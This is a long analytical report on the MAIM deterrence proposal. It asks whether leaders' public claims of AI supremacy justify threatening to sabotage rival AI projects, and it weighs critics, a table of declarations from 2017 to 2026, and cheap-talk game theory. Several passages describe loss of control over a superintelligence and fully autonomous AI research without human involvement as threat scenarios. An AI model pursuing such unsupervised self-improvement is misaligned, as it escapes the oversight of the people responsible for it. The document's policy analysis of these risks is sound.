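# Whether declared ambitions for AI supremacy should justify deterrent threats

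## The question and the proposals that raise it

States now compete openly over artificial intelligence (AI). Heads of government and heads of companies say in public that they intend to lead the field, and some say they intend to dominate it. Since 2025, a group of American strategists has argued that a state seeking an AI advantage from which its rivals could never recover should expect them to threaten its projects with sabotage and, as a last resort, physical attack. The question is how far declaring such an ambition should count as a reason for making the threat.

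Suppose a head of government announces in a speech that the country is racing for global dominance in AI and means to win. A national security adviser in a rival country already knew that the speaker's country had large data centres and good laboratories, and she has received no new intelligence about either. Her minister wants to know by morning whether the speech alone warrants a warning that his government will disrupt the programme if it goes further. If she advises a threat, she risks starting a confrontation between two armed states over campaign talk, but if she advises silence, she risks ignoring the clearest notice of the speaker's intentions she is likely to get.

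### The terms of the problem

In this report, a declaration is a public statement by a leader, government or company that it seeks supremacy, dominance or a decisive lead in AI. A bid for dominance is an actual programme meant to gain an AI advantage that rivals could not recover from. Either can exist without the other. If an adviser treats a harmless project as a bid, that is a false positive, and treating a real bid as harmless is a false negative.

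A declaration bears on a state's intent, but it adds little to what others know about the state's capability, which depends on the chips, power stations and researchers it has.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, defines deterrence as dissuading another party from an unwanted action by communicating a red line and credibly committing to penalize whoever crosses it. A red line is a limit whose crossing is meant to bring a stated response. The commitment is credible when the target believes the threatener has both the means to respond and the will to accept the consequences of using them. Abecassis also adopts the standard distinction in strategic studies between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial makes the unwanted action likely to fail, as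 when a state arms an ally against invasion. Punishment, such as economic sanctions, would leave the aggressor worse off even if the action succeeded.

Compellence is the economist Thomas Schelling's term for using a threat to make a state do something, or stop something it is already doing. Strategists usually consider it harder than deterrence because the target has to back down publicly. The adviser's case falls awkwardly between the two. A government that announces it is racing has already started, so it is too late to deter it from starting, and others can only demand that it stop or go no further than a certain point.

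Writers on AI often confuse pre-emptive and preventive attacks. A pre-emptive attack strikes an enemy who is about to strike, while a preventive attack uses force or sabotage against a danger expected later. Disabling a data centre because of what its owner might build there in two years is preventive, whatever the attacker calls it. Governments have generally found preventive attacks much harder to defend, for legal reasons that a later section explains.

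Issuing a threat and carrying it out are separate decisions, and a rival's declaration can be a reason for either. A government might issue a warning because of what a rival has said, but threaten sabotage only if the rival takes a further step, such as running a certain kind of research system. The declaration is then the reason for the threat, and the further step is the trigger, the event that leads the government to carry it out. Alternatively, the declaration itself could be the trigger, so that the government would respond to speech with sabotage. The standard of evidence for a warning should be close to the standard for an attack, even though a government can withdraw a mistaken warning and cannot withdraw a strike. A government that does nothing when a rival crosses a line it has drawn loses credibility it may need elsewhere, so it should not issue a threat that it would be unwilling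 to carry out on the evidence it is likely to have.

### What MAIM would deter

The idea of attacking AI projects to stop them predates the present dispute. In a 2023 TIME article mentioned in MIRI's essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and wrote that signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under this proposal, a country could have been attacked for training a forbidden system, whether its motive was benevolence or conquest.

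In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, took a different route with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD). The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr quotes and then criticises its key sentence, which targets "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". The state's rivals would respond to such a bid with preventive sabotage. The strategy also includes export controls to keep advanced chips out of dangerous hands and investment to keep up with competitors, but Mazarr is right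 to call the deterrent its linchpin.

The argument for it is that a state that builds a superintelligence will either lose control of it, putting everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Rivals have reason to stop the project either way, so the three authors conclude that they will. A government that expects to be sabotaged has less reason to try to build a superintelligence.

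Sabotage would have to be feasible for any of this to work. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, argue that it is, for three reasons. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to see inside. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and a major power could block it for months or years. A developer could repair each of these weaknesses, but the repairs would take time and money away from the race. A later section covers the possible means of sabotage, which escalate from covert interference with a training run to physical damage.

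The proposal's words "aggressive" and "bid" imply intent. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by the same writers published in the week the paper appeared, uses similar language. It describes states that attempt "to seize AI supremacy", expresses hope of restricting rivals' ambitions, and calls for Washington to make clear that destabilising projects, "especially those aiming for superintelligence", will provoke retaliation. A reader who wants to know whether a project aims at superintelligence will naturally begin with what its owners say.

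The underlying dilemma, however, depends much less on intent than the vocabulary suggests. If control fails, the builder's purposes are irrelevant, because a government that wanted only to cure diseases would have put its neighbours in the same danger as one that wanted to rule them. If control holds, Hendrycks and Khoja argue, rivals still could not trust the builder's good intentions. They write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful purposes. But if rivals should give no weight to a promise of restraint, it is not obvious why they should give much weight to a boast of dominance. One possible reason is that governments have a standing motive to reassure, whereas admitting ambition seems to go against their interest. The MAIM literature offers no evidence on whether it does.

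Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give weight to an announced aim in one place, where they oppose a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, had recommended this state-led crash programme, modelled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The three object partly to its "stated goal" of using superintelligence to gain a strategic monopoly, and they expect that China would not wait for the result. Construction on that scale would be hard to hide and would cause alarm even without a stated goal. But the stated goal removes an innocent explanation, because rivals who might have taken the buildings for a commercial or scientific venture would have the government's own word that they are neither. The announcement therefore matters as evidence of what a huge, visible programme is for. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do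 not consider a declaration with no programme behind it.

### The argument that seeking dominance is an act of war

Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja went further, writing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". If that were right, it might answer the adviser's question, because a government that announces an act of war leaves its rivals little doubt about its intentions.

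They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Its rivals would then survive only at its discretion, and no assurance could make that tolerable to them. The most likely way for a state to get that far ahead is what they call an intelligence recursion, "fully autonomous AI research and development", in which AI systems design their successors at machine speed and a lead of a few months becomes impossible to close. They conclude that the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others, and that a rival threatening to sabotage the attempt is defending a balance of power.

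They concede that few governments yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but reply that norms follow strategic facts, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This forecast may prove correct, but it does not help an adviser who has to justify a threat under today's norms. It also leaves open what "pursuing" dominance covers. The word could apply as soon as a government's leader adopts the aim, or only when the government does the thing that could bring dominance about. The four steps support the second reading, because each concerns what a working superintelligence, or a recursion on the way to one, would allow its owner to do. None of them shows that having the aim, or declaring it, harms anybody.

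Hendrycks and Khoja use declarations as evidence that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on how a temporary lead might become "a durable advantage" once AI systems help to make smarter ones, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. They add that states cannot rest their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. The quotations are fair, but both remarks are conditional. Amodei describes what a lead could become, and Altman describes what would follow if research sped up. Neither says in the quoted words that his company has a programme to put the rest of the world at a permanent disadvantage. The remarks make it more credible that automated research is coming. But MAIM proposes to deter governments, and the remarks are much weaker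 evidence that a government means to use automated research for domination.

When Hendrycks and Khoja specify what should trigger sabotage, they point to activity rather than statements. Their example is a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state engineering the next generation of AI without human involvement, which they distinguish from research that AI merely assists. A reader defending the proposal in the comments on another essay drew the same boundary, arguing that a recursion is a "bid for dominance" in the paper's sense because it could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability, while other kinds of development might not. This definition depends on the activity and its effect, so a declaration of ambition is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it.

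Consistency also gives them a reason not to base threats on declared aims. Taken literally, the op-ed calls for retaliation against rival projects that aim for superintelligence, and the reply to critics says that most frontier companies are planning for the process that leads there. If the aim were the trigger, threats would already be due against much of the industry, and other states would be entitled to make them against American firms. Neither essay draws that conclusion.

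### Objections and replies

On 13 March 2025 RAND, the American policy research organisation, published the first substantial criticism, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). One of its objections was that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development is itself "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. But a threat can be both coercive and defensive. More seriously, their reply assumes that the rival is bidding for complete power, which is what the adviser has been asked to determine. If the rival is making such a bid, a threat of sabotage looks proportionate. If its leader was talking to voters, the threat is the first hostile act.

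Rehman and colleagues also doubted that even a credible threat would deter, because a state loses about as much by halting a programme as by having it sabotaged. If the existing programme is worth C to the state, a completed superintelligence is worth V, and sabotage succeeds with probability p, then halting loses C for certain, while racing loses C with probability p and gains V with probability 1 − p. Racing is therefore the better choice whenever p is below one, because at worst the state loses what it would have lost by halting. To deter racing, the threatener must add a further penalty P to successful sabotage, and P must exceed (V + C)(1 − p)/p. If sabotage works half the time, the penalty must exceed the combined value of the superintelligence and the existing programme.

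Abecassis reached a similar conclusion through verbal argument. He judged that sabotage mostly causes delay. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon used against Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and in the tabletop exercises he had seen, espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes slowed AI development without halting it. Deterrence by denial would therefore fall short, and whoever made the threat would drift towards punishment, attacking targets unrelated to AI.

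Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to this than their critics allow. They would attach the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all recursion, so that a state could comply by giving up one line of research and keep the rest of its programme. Compliance would then require a much smaller sacrifice than C. They add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down. But this answer depends on the threat being narrow. A state cannot partly comply with a threat against ambition itself. It must either abandon the aim entirely, which no outsider could verify, or stop talking about it, which is easy but has no effect.

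Much of the remaining argument is about red lines. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and found that it lacked most of what had made the older doctrine work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI development is incremental, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Abecassis added that a red line at recursion comes about as late as possible, leaving a rival very little time to notice and react, and that noticing is already hard. He would prefer earlier lines, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

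Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no one has taken down the US power grid. Law also relies on inexact words like "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) would mean too little to guide anyone. When an interviewer for Lawfare, a site on national security law, suggested to Hendrycks that a system superintelligent only in hacking or in designing biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, he answered that it would depend, which would give a rival government little help in working out what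 it must avoid.

None of these writers asks how well a declaration would work as a red line, but the conditions for successful deterrence in MIRI's essay can be used to judge it. Abecassis lists seven, and three concern the line itself: the target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing it, the threatener can monitor it, and the threatener can communicate it clearly. A ban on declarations of supremacy does well on monitoring, since anyone can watch a speech, while judging a model's abilities from abroad is guesswork. This visibility may be why declarations attract governments that want something definite to react to. The ban does tolerably on clarity. It fails the first condition completely, because a state can make a full bid for dominance without announcing it.

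Hendrycks and Khoja do not address how the grid example can also be used against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite the same American posture, set out in the 2018 nuclear review, as a reason to doubt MAIM. If the United States might answer a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China might well decide against sabotaging an American data centre, so the ambiguity that protects the grid also protects the AI project. Mazarr later doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM, unlike MAD, needs no guaranteed retaliation and no attribution of attacks, because its purpose is to disable a project before it matures. But the target must still believe that the saboteur would accept the consequences.

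The original RAND commentary warned, in words that Mazarr repeats, of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories in a state close to paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their doctrine, which at least supplies communication, gradual steps and verification. Some of the danger surely would exist anyway, but a doctrine can make it worse through the warning signs it sets for officials, and the two camps disagree about conduct as well as words. For Hendrycks and Khoja, a state that hardens its data centres and dismisses demands for transparency, even under rising pressure, has given "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. Mazarr recommends that the United States harden, disperse and conceal its AI infrastructure so that no one can gain by attacking it, and that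 it formally promise not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja would thus see evidence of aggression in the same hardening and secrecy that Mazarr recommends to keep the peace. If such expensive measures are this ambiguous, a statement in a speech is likely to be at least as ambiguous.

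Mazarr's deepest disagreement is over whether total dominance in AI can be seized at all. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and its military use. If he is right, no programme can deliver the dominance a leader promises, and a threat in response would be meant to deter something that cannot happen. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, the promise could come true quickly. Neither side can prove its forecast, and a leader's declaration doesn't help settle the question, because the leader knows no more about the technology's future than they do.

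Oscar Delaney has since tried to quantify the dispute in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which divides MAIM into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if America alone has superintelligence. If China does expect it, he gives about a 60 per cent chance of Chinese sabotage serious enough to delay American development by six months or more, and if that happens, about a 60 per cent chance that America will back down. The chance of all three is roughly 25 per cent. Delaney presents these figures as guesses, though they are informed ones, and they help show how a declaration could affect the outcome. An American president who announced a drive for dominance would presumably make Chinese fears of disempowerment more likely. If that raised the first figure to 90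 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 32 per cent. But a president who has promised victory in public will also find it harder to back down, and if the last figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent, the overall chance would return to about 25 per cent. The speech would then have made sabotage more likely but less likely to succeed, which is bad for both countries.

Delaney's estimate concerns what states will do, which is a separate question from what they ought to do. The proposal's supporters have tended to treat the two as one. In *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation*, a statement from the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy organisation linked to Hendrycks's centre, director Varun Krovi described the paper as "a call to action". As a prediction, MAIM gives leaders a reason to be careful what they say, since frightened rivals may respond to it. This does not show that the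 rivals would be justified in responding, and the adviser has to say whether her own government would be.

### Three answers the adviser could give

She could tell the minister that the speech is enough to justify a threat, because the government has admitted its bid for dominance and waiting for proof means waiting until the project is too far advanced to stop. The phrase "act of war" and the op-ed's language about states that attempt to seize supremacy suggest this view, although the writers put their red line elsewhere. The position holds only if most leaders who announce such aims pursue them and are able to make progress.

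Or she could say that the speech counts only alongside other evidence. It should change her estimate of what the rival intends, by an amount that depends on who spoke, to whom, and what the speaker stood to lose by saying it. The case for a threat would then rest on that estimate together with evidence of capability and conduct. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat the stated goal of a Manhattan Project roughly this way. But it is hard to decide how much the speech should change the estimate, and an adviser who calls it "one factor among several" but can't say how large a factor hasn't told the minister much.

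The adviser could also tell him to ignore the speech. Politicians boast to voters and executives boast to investors. Game theorists call a boast cheap talk if the speaker can make it and abandon it without consequence, since insincere speakers can then make it as easily as sincere ones. She would base her advice on the chips, the power supply and the research, and it would be the same if the speech had never taken place. Hendrycks and Khoja's remark about American assurances to Russia leads to this position if taken to its conclusion. The position is weaker if there are cases in which a leader announced a dangerous aim, foreign governments dismissed it as rhetoric, and he then carried it out.

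## What leaders and companies have declared about AI supremacy

People tend to shorten well-known declarations when they quote them, so an adviser has to establish what the speaker said before weighing it. On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Commentators have quoted the line ever since as a statement of Russian ambition. In the same talk he said that nobody should gain a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead, and he announced no programme for taking the lead.

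Press summaries can also make a text sound more confrontational than it is. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. Based on the article, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026) said Beijing sees AI as the main battleground of its rivalry with the United States. In David Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and names no country. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), an account in the state newspaper China Daily, also uses "major powers". It is clear which powers he meant, but leaving a rival unnamed is milder than naming it, and an adviser who relied on the Journal's report would overstate what Chen wrote.

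### The record since 2017

| Date | Speaker | Words | Audience | Aim | Orders or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council | China to be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030 | Ministries and provinces | Leadership | Staged targets, including a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 |
| 1 Sept 2017 | Vladimir Putin | The leader in AI will be "the ruler of the world" | Schoolchildren | None stated for Russia | None |
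| 19 Nov 2024 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI | Congress | Getting AGI first | Recommendation only |
| 23 Jan 2025 | Donald Trump, executive order | "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" | Federal agencies | Dominance | An action plan within 180 days |
| 23 July 2025 | White House, AI Action Plan | "a race to achieve global dominance" | Agencies and industry | Dominance | More than 90 recommended federal actions |
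| 24 Nov 2025 | Trump, Genesis Mission order | "a race for global technology dominance" | Energy Department | Dominance through faster science | A national programme in six fields |
| 23 June 2026 | Scott Bessent, US Treasury secretary | China getting ahead is the "biggest risk" | Economic Club of New York | Keeping a lead | None |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | AI should be "always under human control" | National AI conference | Shared control | None |
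| July 2026 | Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.AI | "Touch High Project" | Employees | AI that improves itself | Two years of company research |
| 12 Sept 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" | Policymakers and other companies | A slower pace and a lead over China | Asks Washington to keep chip-export curbs |
| 13 Sept 2026 | Chen Yixin | "firmly retain the initiative" (quoting Xi) | Chinese officials | Initiative and security | Calls for new laws and a monitoring platform |
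| 14 Sept 2026 | Trump | "We are leading China, and all others" | Social media followers | Leadership | None |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | The public | A technical milestone | The company's own research |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Trump | "the world leader in superintelligence" | Asia-Pacific leaders | Leadership | None |

The three American government texts of 2025 all use the word "dominance", but more loosely than the MAIM literature does. The Action Plan's opening lines, quoted by TRT World, say that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The dollar dominates world trade in roughly this sense, and other countries resent it without fearing for their survival. But in a quotation at the front of the plan, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which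 a foreign official could reasonably cite as evidence that the United States seeks permanent superiority.

Chinese officials mention dominance only to condemn it. China's 2017 plan aims for leadership in AI by 2030. Chen writes of seizing and retaining "the initiative" through self-reliance and the state's power to mobilise resources across the country. In his July 2026 speech, quoted by Mint, Xi objected to "placing one country's security over that of others", a reference to American controls on chip exports. Mint also reported that some Chinese researchers thought they trailed American laboratories by months or more. A government that is behind has an obvious reason to denounce dominance, so its choice of words is weak evidence that its aims are modest.

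Neither OpenAI's target nor Tang's project mentions beating anyone, so neither is strictly a declaration of supremacy, and an intelligence service that searched only for the language of supremacy would miss both. Yet both come closer than any of the presidential statements to describing AI research that runs without people, which Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as grounds for sabotage. OpenAI restated its target in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*. Tang told his staff that Z.AI, a Chinese AI company, would also put billions of dollars into what he called "extreme safety governance".

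Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is harder to classify because it calls for both restraint and advantage. According to the summary in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), its central condition is that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Taken literally, this would mean giving up the entire American lead for the sake of safety. But Amodei also wants export controls to hold China back, which would preserve the lead or widen it. American readers may mainly notice the call to slow down, while Chinese readers may mainly notice the call to keep China behind.

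### "Superintelligence" in American speeches

On 19 November 2026, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him adding that Americans "just invented SI". If he had meant superintelligence in the sense used in the MAIM proposal, he would have been announcing that America already had what MAIM was designed to prevent.

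Trump meant AI in general. On 29 September he had signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump Renews War on 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2026), from the celebrity news site RadarOnline, reports that the order covers the executive branch's non-statutory documents and applies the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the new term. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes the renaming as part of an attempt to repair AI's poor reputation with American voters.

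The change spoils one of the tests suggested in the MAIM op-ed, whether a project aims for superintelligence. An American agency that buys an office chatbot may now describe it as super intelligence, and the term can mean different things in American documents from before and after 29 September 2026. The confusion could spread beyond American texts. The White House said that Xi had accepted the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an English report of the two leaders' November meeting, still uses "artificial intelligence".

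### Four questions for classifying a declaration

A president who signs an order can commit the state, within the limits that courts and budgets set, but members of a legislature mostly cannot. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reported on an event about export controls with two members of Congress, whom its headline called "American officials". Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain, and Senator Jim Banks called the AI race a moral one. Both men can vote on export controls, but neither can direct a national AI programme. Bessent, who had spoken two days earlier, belongs to the cabinet, so his remark is better evidence of the administration's view.

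Company heads cannot commit the state either, though they can commit the laboratories that build the most advanced systems. Foreign governments may still treat their statements as state policy. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) describes an editorial in the state-owned Global Times that treated Amodei's essay as a Cold War manual for sustaining Washington's dominance, although Amodei runs a private company and was criticising the pace of his own industry.

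**Is the aim leadership, dominance or strategic monopoly?** A leader is ahead of rivals who are still in the race. A dominant country sets the terms on which others use the technology. A strategic monopolist alone holds an advantage from which the others cannot recover, and only this last aim matches the meaning of "bid for dominance" in MAIM. Speakers rarely distinguish between these aims, so the adviser has to look at what they say they want the advantage for. It also helps to ask which area the lead is in. Bauschard lists a dozen possibilities, including benchmark scores, cyber offence, robotics and consumer adoption, and points out that different countries could lead in each. Trump's claim to be "leading China, and all others" does not specify an area.

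These statements had different audiences. Trump's September post about leading China began with a complaint about a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres, so he was arguing with opponents at home. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", largely as part of a quarrel with American news organisations. The Genesis Mission order instructs a government department, and Tang was telling employees what they would work on. People who give instructions usually want them carried out, while a politician addressing voters has reasons to exaggerate. But foreign governments may also be listening. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead, however its advocates justify it at home, could make Beijing think it has little time left to act.

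**What has the speaker ordered or funded?** The adviser should check what an order changes, because the order of 29 September is binding but changes only vocabulary. Some of the most consequential acts come with little rhetoric. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Unlike the speech, the rule affects what computing hardware Chinese companies can use. The adviser should also distinguish a president's instructions from new funding, since a president can redirect departments but only Congress can appropriate money.

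Chen is a minister whose department might plausibly carry out sabotage against a foreign AI project, so his words deserve attention, but the aim he states in his article is defensive. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, he warned that countries with an advantage in AI might "monopolise" industry standards and invoke national security to impose technology controls. His readers were mostly Chinese officials. China Daily reports that he called for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and more research on chips and software, and its account includes no threat against anyone else's programme. An official in Washington who read only that China's spy chief regards AI as a battleground might expect a much more hostile article.

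### Two programmes compared with the Manhattan Project

The commission's recommendation of November 2024 and the Genesis Mission order of November 2025 both invoke the Manhattan Project. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to it. A rival's analyst might easily read the two as stages of one policy.

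The commission cannot commit the United States to anything, because it only advises Congress, which is free to ignore it. Its aim was more alarming, because it wanted the country to race to acquire AGI, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang took the goal of such a project to be a strategic monopoly. The adviser should record the recommendation as evidence that an influential American body wanted a crash programme, and then watch for legislation.

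The Genesis order comes from the president and binds the Energy Department, so it scores much higher on authority and action. Its aim is broader and less threatening than the comparison suggests. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* quotes its goals, including faster scientific discovery and "America's technological dominance and global strategic leadership". The article also lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. A rival could worry about that, particularly in semiconductors and nuclear energy, but the mission is a plan to apply AI to science, and its stated goals do not include building a superintelligence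 or denying one to others.

If the analyst combines the two texts with Trump's words in Shenzhen, he will conclude that the president has ordered a Manhattan Project for superintelligence to achieve global dominance. Although each phrase in that conclusion comes from an official American source, none of the sources orders such a programme. If his government then threatened sabotage, the threat would rest on a mistaken inference from accurate quotations. The United States might still have a secret programme, or might later use the Energy Department's computers for one, but the analyst would need other evidence to show it.

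### Victor Gao's "never allow"

In early September 2026, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, told the Penang Peace Dialogue in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) takes the quotation from the South China Morning Post, and its subtitle describes China as warning the United States. *China desafía a Estados Unidos en la carrera por la inteligencia artificial* (2026), in Peru's La República, went further and reported that Beijing had warned it would not permit American control of AI.

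If Xi had said this, it would have been close to a Chinese version of MAIM, announced by someone with the means to attempt it. Foreign governments would have had to ask what Beijing counted as dominance and what it would do in response, and Xi would have risked his credibility if another country appeared to reach dominance and he did nothing. Gao commands no forces and cannot issue export licences, so China would break no promise by doing nothing if America pulled further ahead. He also did not say at what point China would act. As means, he mentioned open-source AI, which would weaken a monopoly through competition, and China's control of rare earths, which only the government could use as a weapon.

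Official Chinese language in the same months was more careful. Chen wrote that China would "firmly oppose hegemonism and technological barriers", but a government can oppose something without acting against it. When Xi met Trump in November, Xi asked for more communication on AI's safety risks. Trump came closer to Gao's phrasing. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him saying "we won't allow that to happen" about attempts to "control or stifle" the technology. He was talking about regulation, but he can commit his government, so a Chinese official considering sabotage would have more reason to take his statement seriously than an American official would have to take Gao's seriously.

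The adviser should not discard Gao's remark altogether. Chinese think tanks have links to the state, and a government may let a commentator say what it is not ready to say itself. She could ask her embassy in Beijing whether any ministry has repeated the remark, and watch for new limits on rare-earth exports that officials connect to AI. Unless she finds either, she should record the remark as a commentator's opinion.

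## How much a declaration reveals about intent

Once the adviser has an accurate record of what a leader said, she has to decide how much it should change her estimate of what he intends to do. She does not know his plans, and he may gain if she misjudges them. Economists and political scientists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, and most of their results support treating speeches with caution.

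### Talk that costs nothing

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender who knows a fact that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message may be false, and sending it does not directly affect either side's payoff. When the two want different things, the sender never reveals the fact exactly. He divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth. The receiver learns more when their preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) repaired a flaw in the proof and confirmed the theorem.

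Suppose the strength of a government's AI programme lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A rival wants to respond to the true strength, while the government wants the rival to respond as if the programme were stronger by b. In the simplest version of the model, the government can send at most N distinct messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. If b is 0.05, N is 3, and the messages amount to "weak" (below about 0.13), "middling" (0.13 to 0.47) and "strong" (anything higher). The ranges widen towards the top, so "strong" is the least precise message and covers more than half the scale. Once b reaches 0.25, the rival learns nothing from the government's messages.

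Governments competing over AI presumably have strongly conflicting interests when they talk about their own strength. Their interests are closer on accidents, since none of them wants a system that nobody can control. So a rival's warning that one of its models has behaved dangerously deserves more belief than its claim to be winning.

### Why governments misrepresent themselves

The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because fighting is expensive, he argues, two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to a war. One reason they fail is that each has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and may gain by misrepresenting it. A government may exaggerate either to deter challenges or win concessions. It may also hide its strength to keep an adversary from preparing,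 or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

In Fearon's model, state B can first announce which interests it would fight for. State A then decides how much of a disputed stake to seize, and B gives way or fights. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, A makes the same demand whatever B says, provided A does not choose its demands at random. If some announcement persuaded A to take less, every B would make it, even one that did not intend to fight, so A would have no reason to believe it.

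The crisis of July 1914 shows the danger of dismissing declarations too confidently. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. The Germans had a sound reason to discount it, because a bluffing Russia would have said the same thing, but Russia did fight. When a statement carries little information, a listener should stay close to her previous estimate rather than conclude that the speaker is bluffing.

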